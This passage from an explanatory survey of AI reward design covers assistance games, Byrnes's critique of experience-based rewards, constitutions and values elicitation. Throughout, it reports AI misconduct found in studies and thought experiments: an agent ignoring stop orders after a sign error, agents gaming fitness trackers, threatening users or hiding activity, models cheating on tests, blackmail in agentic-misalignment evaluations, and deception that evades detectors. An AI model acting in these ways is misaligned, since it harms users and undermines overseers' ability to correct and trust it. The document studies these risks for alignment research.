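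The robot may still enter the lava even if it is uncertain about the reward for doing so. Suppose each square scores −1 and entering lava is equally likely to add −10, 0 or 10. A path of five squares, one of them lava, scores −15, −5 or 5, for an average of −5. A detour of nine squares scores −9. A robot that maximises the average score crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot choose the path with the best worst case, which is the detour.

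In simulation, this robot largely avoided lava even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did less well when its reward used a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains, and this classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, as the researchers admit. Their method also requires the candidate rewards to include the true one, or something close to it, and assumes that designers' errors are not systematic. The researchers expected the next step to be robots that use their uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

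### Assistance games

Some of the same researchers had already described a setting in which a machine has a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The two of them try to maximise

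E[Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_t, b_t; θ)]

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t the human's action, b_t the machine's, and γ the discount. The machine's payoff is the human's actual reward and not the human's opinion of the result. It therefore gains nothing by hiding an error message from the user, which was the incentive Lang and colleagues found in RLHF.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, the human makes two office items, then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A machine that initially considered every θ equally likely would infer only that θ is above 0.5 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, she loses 0.04, but a machine that correctly infers that θ is close to 0.5 makes 50 of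 each, worth 50.

Researchers could previously solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in Minecraft with more than 10^400. The player has a blueprint of a house, which the assistant must infer from the player's actions. Each correct change to a block earns one point, and each incorrect change loses one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the goal and the player's next action, then uses these predictions to search ahead for a good move.

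With a simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3% and reduced the player's actions by only four. Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other misplaced ones.

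These are good results for a method many had dismissed as unworkable, but the study did not compare it with full RLHF. The assistant also learned with a simulated player based on only 18 recorded sessions by five people, and an assistant with a poor model of its user may misread what the user does. During training, a program could calculate the reward exactly from the blueprint. Few requests to a chatbot come with a blueprint, so Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a second language model, given a description of the user's task, could judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained this way would gain less by fooling the user but could still gain by fooling the judge.

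A language model can also use the idea without further training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that lists what the user might mean, estimates how much an answer would improve its work, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's time. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure of its interpretation, a correct result is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question loses 1 point. Acting at once is worth 7 points on average and asking first is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong result afterwards, also for a loss of 1 point, acting at once is worth 7 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 points, so the assistant should act without asking.

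On a benchmark of household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions the longer they reasoned. Another language model played the user in these tests, so they did not measure how patient or vague real people would be.

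Advocates also hoped that uncertainty would make a machine accept being switched off, since an order to stop is evidence that its plan is bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a programming error can remove this incentive. In its example, one action is worth 2 − 52θ, another is worth 1, and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In a tenth of cases, a sign error makes the machine calculate the first action's value as 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the machine chooses the first action whatever the human communicates about θ, even if the human orders it to stop. When θ is 1, which happens with the error in 5% of all cases, the result is a loss of 50. This adds an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, more than the machine can gain from the other 95%.

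Defenders can reply that the incentive survives if the designers get the model right. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. But people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake. Carey prefers to hard-code obedience to a stop order, so that safety depends on one small component that engineers can verify. In his example, this makes the expected result positive again, unless the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Uncertainty about the goal seems to give a machine a good reason to ask questions, but it seems too unreliable to serve as the final safeguard.

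### A reward that users adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a reward that changes as the user reacts to the results. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, and they point out that many measurements are already available to learn from, such as exam results, heart rates, sales and energy use. A neural network would combine some of these into a reward suited to the user's goal. Byrnes quotes the proposal at length and criticises it in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025).

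For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might be

reward = a × hours of sleep + b × steps taken − c × resting heart rate

The agent learns from this formula continually, while the user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust a, b and c. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning. The reports could also correct an omission from the reward, such as the neglect of well-being in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of recommended content. Silver has said that if a system made so many paperclips that people became distressed, their distress would change the combination of measurements it was pursuing.

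Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. If the reward depends on reported satisfaction, the agent could use threats to get favourable reports. He calls a reward with 100 adjustable weights "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because adding measurements doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous.

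Byrnes acknowledges that people today can train an agent, notice a problem such as the paint shaker, and change the reward. He expects this cycle to fail once an agent can foresee the changes and plan around them, for example by hiding what it is doing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of repeatedly replacing the proxy has the same weakness. Limiting the reward to the next hour would weaken the motive for such plans, as Byrnes accepts, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

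His forecast is based on how these algorithms work, because nobody has built the kind of agent that Silver and Sutton describe. He was more optimistic about existing models. In the discussion of his post, he expected companies to soon correct the obvious lying and cheating of OpenAI's o3 without new ideas. He was partly right. By December 2026 the best models rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, but the attack on Hugging Face came more than a year after his prediction. Both facts are consistent with his argument, because developers can correct only the misconduct they detect.

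### Rewards for internal states

Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he writes that almost every reward in the research literature is behaviourist. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he gives the example of a penalty for lying, which is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying because it applies only when something detects the lie. Training then discourages clumsy lies but can still reward careful ones.

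A non-behaviourist reward would also depend on what the system is thinking. An artificial version might lower the reward when it detected an intention to deceive, using the kind of tool Anthropic's investigators used to look inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for awareness of being tested.

Byrnes thinks human social drives already work this way. He imagines a button that would vaporise a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse. Nobody would find out, but he would refuse to press it because thinking about the aliens immediately feels bad. People similarly take pride in imagining what their friends would think of them, even when alone. A machine with a behaviourist reward has no such experience when it breaks a rule unobserved.

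Byrnes's proposed mechanism starts with inborn circuits that respond to human faces and voices. While other people are present, these circuits train a detector of people and their feelings. When nobody is there, the detector stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people. If it kept learning, it would gradually stop responding to thoughts about absent friends, because those thoughts are never accompanied by the sound of a friend crying, and compassion for them would fade. Byrnes describes this account as hypotheses that need experimental data.

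Pausing the learning is also relevant to a wider trade-off between what Byrnes calls over-sculpting and under-sculpting. Training shapes an agent's desires to match its reward. If this goes too far, the agent learns to exploit errors in the reward. If it stops too soon, the agent's desires depend on the order in which it learned things and may generalize badly to new situations. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had a desire that needed more shaping. Byrnes thinks stopping all such learning after a fixed time is too crude and prefers to pause it selectively, but he says he has no complete solution.

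An artificial detector of bad intentions would also be a proxy. A network penalised for one pattern of activity might learn to deceive using another, and the detector would then no longer provide a useful reward signal or warn developers of the deception. Keeping the detector fixed doesn't prevent this, because the rest of the network keeps adapting.

Critics can go further and argue that no single score stays safe under heavy optimisation, whatever it is computed from. Byrnes partly agrees: he offers to show how an agent would game any reward readers propose for promoting human well-being, and he allows that a good one may not exist. But most people are kind at least some of the time, which he takes as evidence that some reward function can produce kindness. He also thinks pride differs from an ordinary goal because it depends on what someone is doing now. An agent that wants people to end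 up in control might seize power and return it later, whereas one that wants them to remain in control could not.

The human example is encouraging but is far from a guarantee. Byrnes himself notes that Europeans killed and enslaved Native Americans when it profited them, and they presumably had the same social drives as everyone else. Most people also have little power to optimise their own reward signals, and the woman with the electrode in her brain neglected her family once she could do so.

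A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposed a score that is meant to withstand optimisation:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the amount of resources an AI receives and α sets how cautious it is. If α is 1, a certain payment of 2 has a utility of 0.86, and no amount of resources has a utility above 1. An attempt to seize power that has a 50% chance of success, and yields nothing if it fails, therefore has an expected utility of at most 0.5, so the AI does better to work for the payment. At a 90% chance of success, it might rebel unless the payment rose to at least 2.3. The formula limits how much the AI can gain from a gamble, but it protects people only if training produces an agent with this attitude to risk.

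### Written principles

All these rewards are numbers attached to situations, without the reasons for the score. Anthropic puts reasons into training through *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour in order to use good judgment in unfamiliar situations. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the document still contains some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

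Claude itself uses the constitution to generate training data. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* lists four kinds: material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. Training can use the first three as text for the model to imitate. The rankings can serve as preference labels, but they have the weaknesses of any judgment by another model.

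The best evidence that such documents matter comes from an experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026). After pretraining, they trained models on synthetic documents that discussed a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. The examples were compatible with both sets of values, much as the reward in CoinRun was compatible with two goals.

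Anthropic also compared explanations with demonstrations in a post on its Alignment Science Blog. It reports that one intervention reduced bad behaviour on its tests of agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent may harm the people it works for. But the intervention did not improve results on separate automated audits, so it mainly made misalignment harder to detect. Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs did improve alignment, although they looked nothing like the tests. Conversations in which Claude advised someone facing an ethical problem also did.

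According to a summary of Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, the documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. Three million tokens of advice conversations were as effective as 84 million tokens of artificial temptations. This is substantial evidence that explanations generalise better than demonstrations alone. However, a 19% rate is still far from zero, and the evidence comes from the company that wrote the constitution and concerns its own models.

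In 2024, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman criticised constitutions as too vague to guide behaviour. Several principles may apply to one answer, nothing settles which takes priority, and nobody can tell afterwards which the model used. The 2026 document is much more detailed than the short lists of principles they were writing about, and it ranks its main priorities. This answers part of the complaint, but a reader still cannot trace a given answer back to a passage.

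A model can also describe a principle well and then fail to follow it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals". Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which the company released months later, still cheated in some of Gray Swan's runs.

### Asking people in a more structured way

Whoever writes a constitution decides what goes into it. Two other proposals start by asking people what they want, in a way that gathers more information than a choice between two answers.

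Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, aim to let non-experts build a reward in three steps. The user first lists objectives and asks why each one matters until only fundamental ones remain. Someone planning car journeys might begin with avoiding traffic and tolls, and end with saving time and money. The user then picks a measure for each fundamental objective, such as trip duration in seconds.

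The second step removes redundant measurements. If a designer measures all the causes of an outcome, the method lets those measurements replace measuring the outcome. An algorithm then finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers everything. This substitution is risky when an agent can change how causes lead to outcomes, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

The last step finds a weight for each remaining measurement by asking the user about hypothetical trade-offs. Suppose saving a minute has weight w and saving a dollar has weight 1 − w. If the user would rather save 10 minutes than $10, then 10w exceeds 10(1 − w), so w is above one half. If they would then rather save $15 than 5 minutes, w is below three quarters. Each question is designed to halve the remaining range, so ten answers reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size.

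The method skips any question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that the method can't detect a mistaken answer. If w is really 0.7 and a hurried user answers the first question wrongly, the method rules out everything above one half, and later answers can only bring the estimate close to that limit. RLHF's repeated comparisons are less efficient, but they let engineers average out such errors.

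The reward is also a weighted sum, which cannot represent Hibbard's mother or any absolute priority. Some of the measurements are easy to game. The framework suggests using peak acceleration to represent collisions, but hitting a pedestrian slowly would barely change that measurement. To address this, the framework recommends using several measurements, chosen so that an agent could satisfy them all only by doing roughly what the user wants. This is sensible, but finding such a set is most of the original problem. Shi and Knox have not yet tested the framework in an experiment.

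In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman ask about values instead of trade-offs. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use when choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might consider whether it is open, which is a practical matter, and whether it allows an intimate conversation, which reflects a value.

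A chatbot interviews each participant about how to respond to a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to and records the answers on a "values card". One participant might first say "pro-choice", which gives a model little guidance. After the interview, their card might list whether a response helps the girl make her own decision without imposing another agenda. A participant who first appealed to religious authority might end up with a card about helping her find people of greater wisdom and experience. These two cards are easier to reconcile than the participants' first answers.

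Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser for a particular situation. Their judgments form a "moral graph", in which each link leads from one value to another that people consider wiser. The graph records context, so honesty towards a patient and honesty in a negotiation can remain separate values. It also avoids averaging, which would give hasty and considered views equal weight.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Although nobody had designated experts, the values of people with relevant experience often ranked highest, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion.

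Such agreement is valuable, especially on subjects where people usually trade slogans, but participants may have agreed because the cards were well written. A language model phrased the cards and could have made different views sound more alike than they were. The researchers can answer that participants saw their own cards and overwhelmingly endorsed them, and that anyone can inspect the graph, unlike the weights of a reward model. They left training a model on the graph to future work. That would require turning the graph into a score, and a capable system could then search for answers that seem to fit the wisest card without helping the person who asked.
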